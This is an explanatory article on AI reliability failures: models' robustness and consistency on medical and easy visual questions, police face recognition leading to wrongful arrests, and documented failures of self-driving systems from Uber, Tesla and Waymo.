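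Such counts may be too low because a successful evasion can go unnoticed. It also wasn't always clear whether the survey's respondents were describing an attack or an ordinary fault. Still, blur and odd wording occur without an attacker, so they are more likely than attacks to cause problems in most deployed systems.

### An altered medical exam

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models that do well on medical exams still do well after a small change to the questions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the replacement was now the right choice. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

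| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(These figures follow the paper's table. Its text assigns three of the falls to different models, but the table's counts add up.)

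Bedi and colleagues took the drops in accuracy as a sign that the models were matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning about the patient. They may be right, but the change probably also made the task harder. The patient and the question stayed the same, but a model now had to reject every specific answer instead of recognising a correct one. No doctors took both versions of the test, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

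The comparison between models is more persuasive. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each got 63 of the original 68 questions right, but DeepSeek-R1 got 57 of the altered ones right and Gemini only 40, a gap nobody could have predicted from their original scores. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy. All six models are now old, and The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* pointed out that the study left out some of the stronger reasoning models of its year.

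### Easy questions, asked many times

Newer models do much better, but they still make some surprising mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. A variant might rename the people in a puzzle or rearrange a picture, which can change the right answer but not the skill required.

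The researchers put each question to each model six times. From the results they estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, on four tries at the same question, and on all 16 tries when it had four at each version in a group. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct. Four of the 18 models show the range:

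| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Average accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Consistent accuracy is the share of tasks on which every answer is right, and it can be far lower. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of ten right answers in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. A clerk who used it for ten steps a day would get at least one error on roughly one day in four.

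A model tends to repeat its errors when it is asked the same question again, because the picture and the model's internal numbers stay the same and little changes except the random element in how it picks its words. If a partly hidden key makes it miscount once, it will probably miscount again. If its errors were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would have got all four tries right 91.5% of the time. Its actual figure was 97.5%, almost as high as for a single try, so nearly all of its wrong answers must come from a few questions that it fails every time. Asking such a model again and taking the majority answer would not help. Across the 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

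A slight change to the question, however, gives the model an almost independent chance of failing. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors on the four versions in each group had been independent, it would have passed 77.4% of the groups, close to its actual 80.5%. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on just one version and got the other three right every time. Different models often failed on the same version, and 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on one spatial puzzle. Switching to another supplier's model may therefore not remove an error.

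Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A language model sorted the errors, and a second one put the share at 72%. Longer reasoning helped much less on vision tasks than on text tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistent score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model missed the detail that had changed and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

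None of these figures is an error rate for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the questions weren't chosen to make those 16 fail.

### People are inconsistent too

People also make mistakes on easy questions. In Kelly and colleagues' study, individuals working without a calculator or other aids got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on a single try. That score is inflated because the researchers had already dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people solved. Before that, people had scored 80.3%. People can also be less consistent than models when a question is reworded. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave matching answers to paraphrased questions about their values about 85% of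 the time, while one model did so about 90% of the time and eight others always did. Those questions have no right answer, however, and on questions that do, a model can be consistently wrong.

The tasks that are hard for people also differ from those that are hard for models. Kelly and colleagues' volunteers did best on vision and worst on mathematical and language tasks, while the models did worst on vision. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on puzzles that require careful looking, such as counting tangled loops, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5, but a supervisor who judges a model's reliability by what people find easy could still check the wrong tasks for errors.

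Nobody in Kelly and colleagues' study answered the same question twice or saw the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%. To get one, researchers would have to give the same people every version several times, with the same tools as the models and far enough apart that they couldn't remember their answers. The questions would also have to come from the work the system is meant to do, rather than from a collection of things models get wrong.

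## Why does police face recognition lead to wrongful arrests?

A face search finds people who look like a suspect, whether or not the suspect's own photograph is in the database. In the known wrongful arrests in the United States and Britain, someone searched with a picture of an offender, the software returned an innocent person who looked similar, and officers treated the similarity as an identification. The software returns more false matches for some groups of people than for others, which affects who is at risk of wrongful arrest. But in many of these cases the police had, or could easily have obtained, evidence that would have cleared the person they arrested.

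### What a search returns

An investigator starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, which is a list of numbers, or vector. Developers train the software so that two photographs of one person produce similar vectors and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software then compares the probe's vector with the vector of every image in a gallery, such as a collection of custody photographs, and ranks the images by similarity. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

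similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The cosine similarity between two face vectors equals 1 when the vectors point in exactly the same direction. Suppliers may present similarity scores as percentages, which makes the scores look like probabilities. In 2024 a Florida police officer applied for a warrant to arrest Robert Dillon and cited "a 93% match on facial features", according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union filed on Dillon's behalf.

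That figure measured only how close two vectors were on one supplier's scale. The chance that two pictures show the same person also depends on how many other faces the software searched and how likely the suspect's photograph was to be in the gallery. If it wasn't there, every candidate is wrong, however high its score. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that British police use with their national database, happened to include a pair of identical twins. Their photographs scored about as high against each other as two photographs of one person typically do. The laboratory also warned that scores from different products can't be compared directly.

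Police can limit the candidate list by capping its length, which was 200 in the British test, by setting a threshold for the score, or both. Without a threshold, the software returns its best matches even when none of them is the right person.

### Why a bigger database produces more lookalikes

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*, and the gallery contains *N* images, none of them of the suspect. The expected number of false matches is then:

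expected false matches = *N* × *f*

The number of false matches in a face recognition search grows with the size of the database. At a false match rate of one in a million, a gallery of 1,000 images produces one false match in about 1,000 searches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the British police database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. At the same rate, each search of that database for somebody who isn't in it produces an average of 19 false candidates.

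The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but data from the British test allow a rough estimate. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images. In 3,914 of the searches, the gallery did not contain the volunteer's own photograph. Of those searches, 2.7% returned at least one false candidate at a threshold of 0.8, an average of at least 0.027 per search. The national database is about 105 times as large, so with the same mix of faces the average would be nearly three false candidates per search.

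This can drastically reduce precision. Suppose half of all searches are for people in the gallery, with one photograph each, and the software finds 99% of them, as it did in the test. At best, 95% of the candidates above the threshold would be the right person in the laboratory's gallery, but only 15% would be in a gallery the size of the national database, with the same software and threshold. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because the real database has a different mix of faces and holds several photographs of some people.

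Poor pictures make the problem worse. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, usually showed them from the front, and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. A surveillance still may be dark, blurred and taken from above, which tends to lower the score of a true match. To keep such matches on the list, an officer has to lower the threshold, which also adds more lookalikes.

### Who gets the most false matches?

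*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, drew wide attention to differences in error rates between groups. It tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study didn't measure the errors that lead to wrongful arrests, because guessing gender is a different task from telling one person from another.

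In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms for false positives, which it defines as incorrect associations between photographs of two different people. Many of the algorithms produced these errors 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others, with high rates among people of African and East Asian descent. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed little difference between groups.

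NIST still tests new versions of face recognition software. Its results show that Cognitec's software, which British police use, improved clearly between 2018 and 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. West African women aged 65 and over had the most false matches. British police had missed some of this progress because they were running version 5.5 when Cognitec already had version 5.9.

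The Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test of that older version in December 2025. Except in the last row, the figures below are the percentages of searches that returned a false candidate when the person was not in the gallery. The last row gives the percentage of searches that found the right person when that person was in it.

| Group | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
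|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| Asian men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| Black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
| Everyone | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| Right person found | 91.9 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

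At a threshold of 0.8, nearly one search in ten for a black woman returned a false candidate, while searches for white men returned almost none. Only 60 black women took part, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, but chance doesn't explain the gap. The gallery held about 30,000 images from each of the six groups, so its make-up doesn't explain the gap either. The software was worse at telling some people apart, but it wasn't uniformly worse for black people. At that threshold, black men had far fewer false matches than Asian men.

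Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed most of the false candidates and lost only 1.6 percentage points of correct ones. At 0.9 no false candidates remained, but another difference appeared: the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the black volunteers. (Writers on fairness disagree about which of these rates a system should equalise.)

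The false candidates also depend on whom the police search for, because most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. When the laboratory weighted the six groups equally and set the threshold at 0.7, black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4%. When it reweighted the searches to match British arrest figures, the share of black women fell to 9% and that of white men rose to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of probes can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

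Police leaders knew of the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report that forces learned of it in September 2024 and that the threshold was then raised, but that forces got the change reversed after complaining that they were getting fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The forces' complaint has some basis, because on poor images a higher threshold probably loses more true matches than the 1.6 points lost in the laboratory's test. But a lower threshold harms innocent people whose photographs happen to be in the database.

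### From a candidate to an arrest

If a face recognition search returns the wrong person, it does no harm as long as an officer investigates and rules that person out, so what officers decide after the search matters as much as the search itself.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his family. Face recognition software had wrongly flagged his driving licence photograph as a likely match for a man who stole watches from a shop in 2018. A witness then picked Williams from a line-up of six photographs, and the police obtained a warrant based only on the match and the line-up. They held him for about 30 hours. When they showed him two stills from the shop's surveillance footage, he answered, "No, this is not me" (Jones, *The Face of Criminality*, 2026). Williams's lawsuit ended in a settlement that changed the department's rules.

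People had more chances to stop Robert Dillon's case. This account comes largely from his lawyers. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office then searched with a picture, probably one of those photographs, and reported the 93% match. He allegedly didn't warn about the picture's quality or say how many other candidates the search had returned.

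The investigating officer phoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer told Dillon he was convinced it was him. In January 2024 the restaurant's manager picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up and said she was 100% sure. She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she remembered the man as a regular customer. Two days later, a check of number-plate readers found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the crime.

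The case then lay idle for six months. When the officer applied for a warrant, he cited the match and the line-up but allegedly left out the number-plate check, the phone call, the distance and the manager's remark about a regular customer. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The lawsuit alleges that the officer left the evidence out knowingly or recklessly, but this has not been proven.

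Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent much longer in jail. Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks, and face recognition identified Lipps as a possible match. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025. She got out on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

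The headline of TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) gives her time in custody as six months, while the article gives 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. The 108 days are only part of the total, which was roughly five to six months based on the dates of her arrest and release. Lipps is suing for $10 million. She alleges that the detective knew she didn't fit the description of the woman on film and failed to disclose that the probe image was the photograph on the fake card. If so, the search had a doubtful starting point, since a forger can alter a photograph or use somebody else's.

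In England, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles from his home in Southampton. His solicitor, Iain Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that Thames Valley Police relied on a match between a security camera still and a custody photograph more than four years old. Choudhury had no convictions, and his picture was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Police held him for almost 10 hours, until the officers who came to interview him saw that he was not the man in the still.

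This is one side's account of a case Choudhury is still pursuing. Gould links the arrest to the higher false positive rate for Asian men. The laboratory's figures make that plausible but can't prove it, because a less biased algorithm might also have returned Choudhury if he resembled the burglar.

Officers may not know that a suspect's name came from face recognition. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail after Maryland police, they say, wrongly accused her of bank fraud. A bank investigator sent a picture of the thief to a national email list, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition had produced the identification, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her.

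### Why a witness picks the same wrong person

In both Robert Williams's case and Dillon's, police could say that a witness had confirmed the match. The witness's choice was much weaker evidence than it appeared, because the software had already selected someone who looked like the offender.

American police commonly build a photographic line-up from one suspect and five fillers, people they know to be innocent and choose because they resemble the suspect. When the suspect is an innocent person found by a face search, his photograph is there because it resembles the offender, while the fillers were chosen only to resemble him. A witness looking for the closest face will probably choose him. In Dillon's case, an officer showed the manager the photographs one at a time and then all six together, which made it easier for her to compare them with each other instead of with her memory.

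An invented example shows how much this weakens a witness's identification. Suppose a witness picks the real offender from an ordinary line-up 60% of the time and an innocent suspect 10% of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds that the police have the right person by 60/10, or six. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike from a gallery of millions, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. The identification then multiplies the odds by only 60/50, or 1.2, but it looks the same to the judge who reads the warrant application.

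The same problem affects an officer who compares the photographs by eye, as the Maryland detectives did with Kimberlee Williams. A close resemblance can mislead a person as well as the software, and automation bias may make the officer less critical of the match. Better confirmation comes from evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone location, payment records, fingerprints or a check of where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

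Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed a line-up of this kind. In 2023, after the city's third known case, Detroit's police chief conceded that "it is possible to taint the photo lineup" by going straight from a search result to a line-up.

### Rules that treat a match as a lead

Most police policies already state that a match is only a lead. Detroit adopted a policy in September 2019 that said so in capital letters, four months before its officers arrested Williams. A Jacksonville Beach order in force from 2022 called search results "strictly investigative leads", but Dillon's lawyers say it did not specify what further evidence an officer needed. The ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* argues from such cases that warnings don't work. They clearly don't work reliably, but a list of failures doesn't show how often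 a warning led an officer to drop a false lead.

Detroit's newer rule, part of its settlement with Williams, bars officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photographic line-up. Indiana has a similar protection in state law. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology.

Courts are beginning to set limits too. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police had arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a false match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he was not at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this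 stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from being sued personally.

Meredith has not found that the detective did wrong, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The detective denies wrongdoing. The quoted principle also covers only a match with no supporting evidence, and police who arrested Williams or Dillon could have pointed to a witness. Detroit's rule directly addresses matches backed by a witness, which probably makes it the more useful model for other departments.

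### The case for using it

Police have good reasons to want a tool like this. In the British test, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery. No officer could go through 180,000 photographs by hand. The technology has also helped in serious cases. After a gunman killed five people at a newspaper office in Annapolis, Maryland, in 2018, police used face recognition to identify a detained suspect who would not give his name. They could photograph him in person and had other evidence against him, so the arrest didn't depend on the match.

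Newer software may also remove much of the difference between groups. The Home Office has bought an algorithm from another supplier, Idemia, for a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm and found no significant variation between groups. This would make the risk of a false match more equal, but it wouldn't remove the gallery effect, since somebody in a database of millions will always be the closest match to a person who isn't in it.

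Defenders also point out that a person checks the results. The Home Office's *Summary* of the Cognitec test describes manual safeguards, already in place before the test, that reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. The laboratory tested only the software, so its false positive rates do not measure how often police investigate the wrong person, let alone arrest them. But checking faces is hard even for specialists. Dillon's lawyers cite an average error rate of about 30% among professional examiners on simulated face recognition tasks.

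Witnesses and detectives identified the wrong people long before police had face recognition. A fair test of its effect would compare wrongful arrests in investigations that used a face search with those in similar investigations that did not. The known cases don't allow this comparison because they include only investigations that used a face search and led to a wrongful arrest.

### Why the counts of wrongful arrests differ

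The ACLU knew of at least seven wrongful arrests involving police face recognition in the United States as of 2024, 14 as of April 2026 and 15 as of June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine as of March 2026.

The number of known wrongful arrests rose from seven to 15 in two years partly because several older cases became public, so the rise doesn't mean that wrongful arrests doubled. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but his case did not become public until January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took nearly five years to become public.

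Counts also depend on which cases they include. The ACLU includes Jason Killinger, whom police arrested in Reno, Nevada, after a casino's system flagged him, but a count limited to police searches would leave him out. The ACLU has described Harvey Murphy's lawsuit over an arrest in Houston, but he is not among the 14 people on its April list. A lawsuit against the Reno police alleges a much larger number, thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. That claim is unproven, and the figure isn't comparable because an arrest can be unlawful if the police lacked sufficient grounds, even if they caught the right person.

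Other cases may never appear on any list. A defendant who doesn't know that police used face recognition can't report it, and some people plead guilty or settle quietly. Courts can also seal or erase the records of people they clear, which protects those people but makes the mistakes harder for others to find. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes an innocent man caught up in a botched Jacksonville investigation. A judge had ordered the records of his case expunged, although one police report survived.

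Even a complete count of wrongful arrests would not give an error rate without the number of searches. London's Metropolitan Police made 31,078 searches of the national database in the year to March 2024, and Police Scotland made 3,813, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review*. To calculate a rate of wrongful arrest from such totals, forces would also have to record how many searches led to an arrest and how many of those arrests were of the wrong person.

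## Why do self-driving systems mishandle ordinary road situations?

A self-driving system has to act on its own interpretation of the road within a second or two, often at 40 mph or more. By contrast, a false match in a police search does no harm until an officer acts on it, and officers usually have time to check. The best-documented self-driving failures involve ordinary hazards such as a person crossing the road, glare, standing water and a stopped school bus. In several of them, the sensors had detected the hazard in good time.

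### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually divide driving into perception, prediction and planning, although developers increasingly train one network to do more than one of these. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar into a list of objects, each with a position and a label such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser light. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path and speed that avoid the objects' predicted positions.

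A mistake at one stage becomes an input to the next. Suppose a woman is 4.2 metres to the left of the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, so she will reach it in three seconds. To calculate this from her positions, the software needs at least two positions and the time between them. If it has only one, it may treat her as standing still. The planner will then drive on, which is the correct decision given the input it received.

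Every self-driving system has an operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks its developer has approved it for. Something has to keep the car inside that domain, and a person may have to take over when the software can't handle a situation.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software never recognised

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own records:

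| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or other, changing several times | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
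| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected the pedestrian when she was still about 110 metres away, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It based its prediction on her earlier positions and on a goal assigned to each label it gave her, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle". Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement and usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software relied on the goal for that label. Vehicles and bicycles normally travel along a lane, so it predicted that she would travel along hers, although she was walking across it.

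Labelling the woman correctly would have solved only part of the problem. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk, and there was none at that spot. It could still have projected her path from her measured speed, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

The software planned to steer right around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, defined as a situation requiring harder or more sudden braking than its limits allowed. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary hard braking. After the delay, the car would brake up to its limit only if that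 could prevent the collision entirely. It couldn't, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much earlier braking would have helped. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the woman, and braking within the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. At 1.2 seconds, it had about 22 metres left and needed at least 26 to stop. Braking immediately at that point would still have softened the impact, but Uber also limited how suddenly the brakes could come on, so the car would have slowed only to about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. Uber later raised that limit fourfold, and under the new limit the car would have slowed to about 23 mph.

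The design relied on the operator to intervene in this kind of emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

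The board also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly, and doing too little about automation complacency, the inattention that sets in when operators rarely have to intervene. Other contributing factors included the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. That left the operator as the only backup, and the alert came too late for her to prevent the crash.

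After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and kept the Volvo's own braking system on. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version and reported that it classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This was Uber's own simulation of a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual crossings. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

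### Tesla: cameras that lose sight of the road

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system, and the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Glare, fog or dust can hide the car ahead, so when the system detects no vehicle, the road may be empty or the cameras' view may be obscured. Tesla therefore added software meant to detect when the view has degraded and warn the driver.

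The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's FSD software works when visibility is poor. Its report *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that injured someone. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

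Google's eye-screening system in Thailand rejected photographs that were too poor to read. If a self-driving system does not warn the driver when its camera images are similarly poor, the driver has no particular reason to take over. Setting the threshold for such warnings is difficult because a sensitive check produces alerts that drivers learn to ignore, but a tolerant one gives no warning in fog.

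Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which implies that it would probably have made no difference to the other six. When NHTSA published its findings in March 2026, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

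The true number of crashes is probably higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD switched on. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The count also cannot be converted into a failure rate without knowing how many miles people drive with FSD in glare and fog.

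In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation that can end in a recall. It estimated that the case covered about 3.2 million vehicles and said it would also examine six more recent incidents. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, with answers due by 12 August. Public reports since then show no recall or closure.

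In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requests counts of true and false alarms, and asks whether changes to reduce needless braking made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it describes as particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras.

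Several questions concern what Tesla has told drivers. The letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and another that promotes making espresso while the car drives. NHTSA noted that the drivers may not have known that conditions exceeded what the system could handle, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves, though it has not found that these posts caused any of the crashes.

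### Waymo and the flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car had detected enough to justify stopping. The fault was in its response, because the software could slow for such water on faster roads without stopping.

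Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles, covering versions that went back to March 2022. It had no new software ready, so as an interim remedy it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from times and places where fast roads were more likely to flood. Waymo did this on the day of the incident, much faster than engineers could safely write and test a new driving behaviour.

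This kind of restriction doesn't improve what the car does when it meets deep water. It depends on forecasting where the water will be, so it could fail after a burst pipe or a sudden storm. Uber's test system had a comparable gap. Its software prevented automated driving outside the mapped routes, but the operator had to judge whether the weather was within limits.

The company also has to lift restrictions eventually if it wants the business, and the fault may still be there when it does. After its recall over flooded roads, Waymo issued another in 2026 for cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo again used restrictions, limiting freeway driving while it developed software to recognise and avoid the zones. Yet *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the company's new recall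 documents that its cars were involved in 11 further incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but California banned its cars from the state's freeways, and the company withdrew them from freeways across the country. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with two rules that were each reasonable. Waymo programmed its cars to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, as American drivers generally must. It also programmed them to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The second rule had been in the software for some time without causing this problem.

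A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older rule then took effect, and the car moved off while the stop arm was still out.

Engineers call this a regression, a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. Regressions are hard to catch because testing the changed part alone may not reveal them. The new prediction method could have been more accurate overall and still have triggered a rule in the planner that the method's developers weren't thinking about. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical because a system with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs of rules, and each pair would need testing in different traffic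 conditions.

Waymo's monitoring detected the problem. The first known event happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outranked staying stopped for a school bus. NHTSA received the recall report for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault in the report and said that it had caused no collisions.

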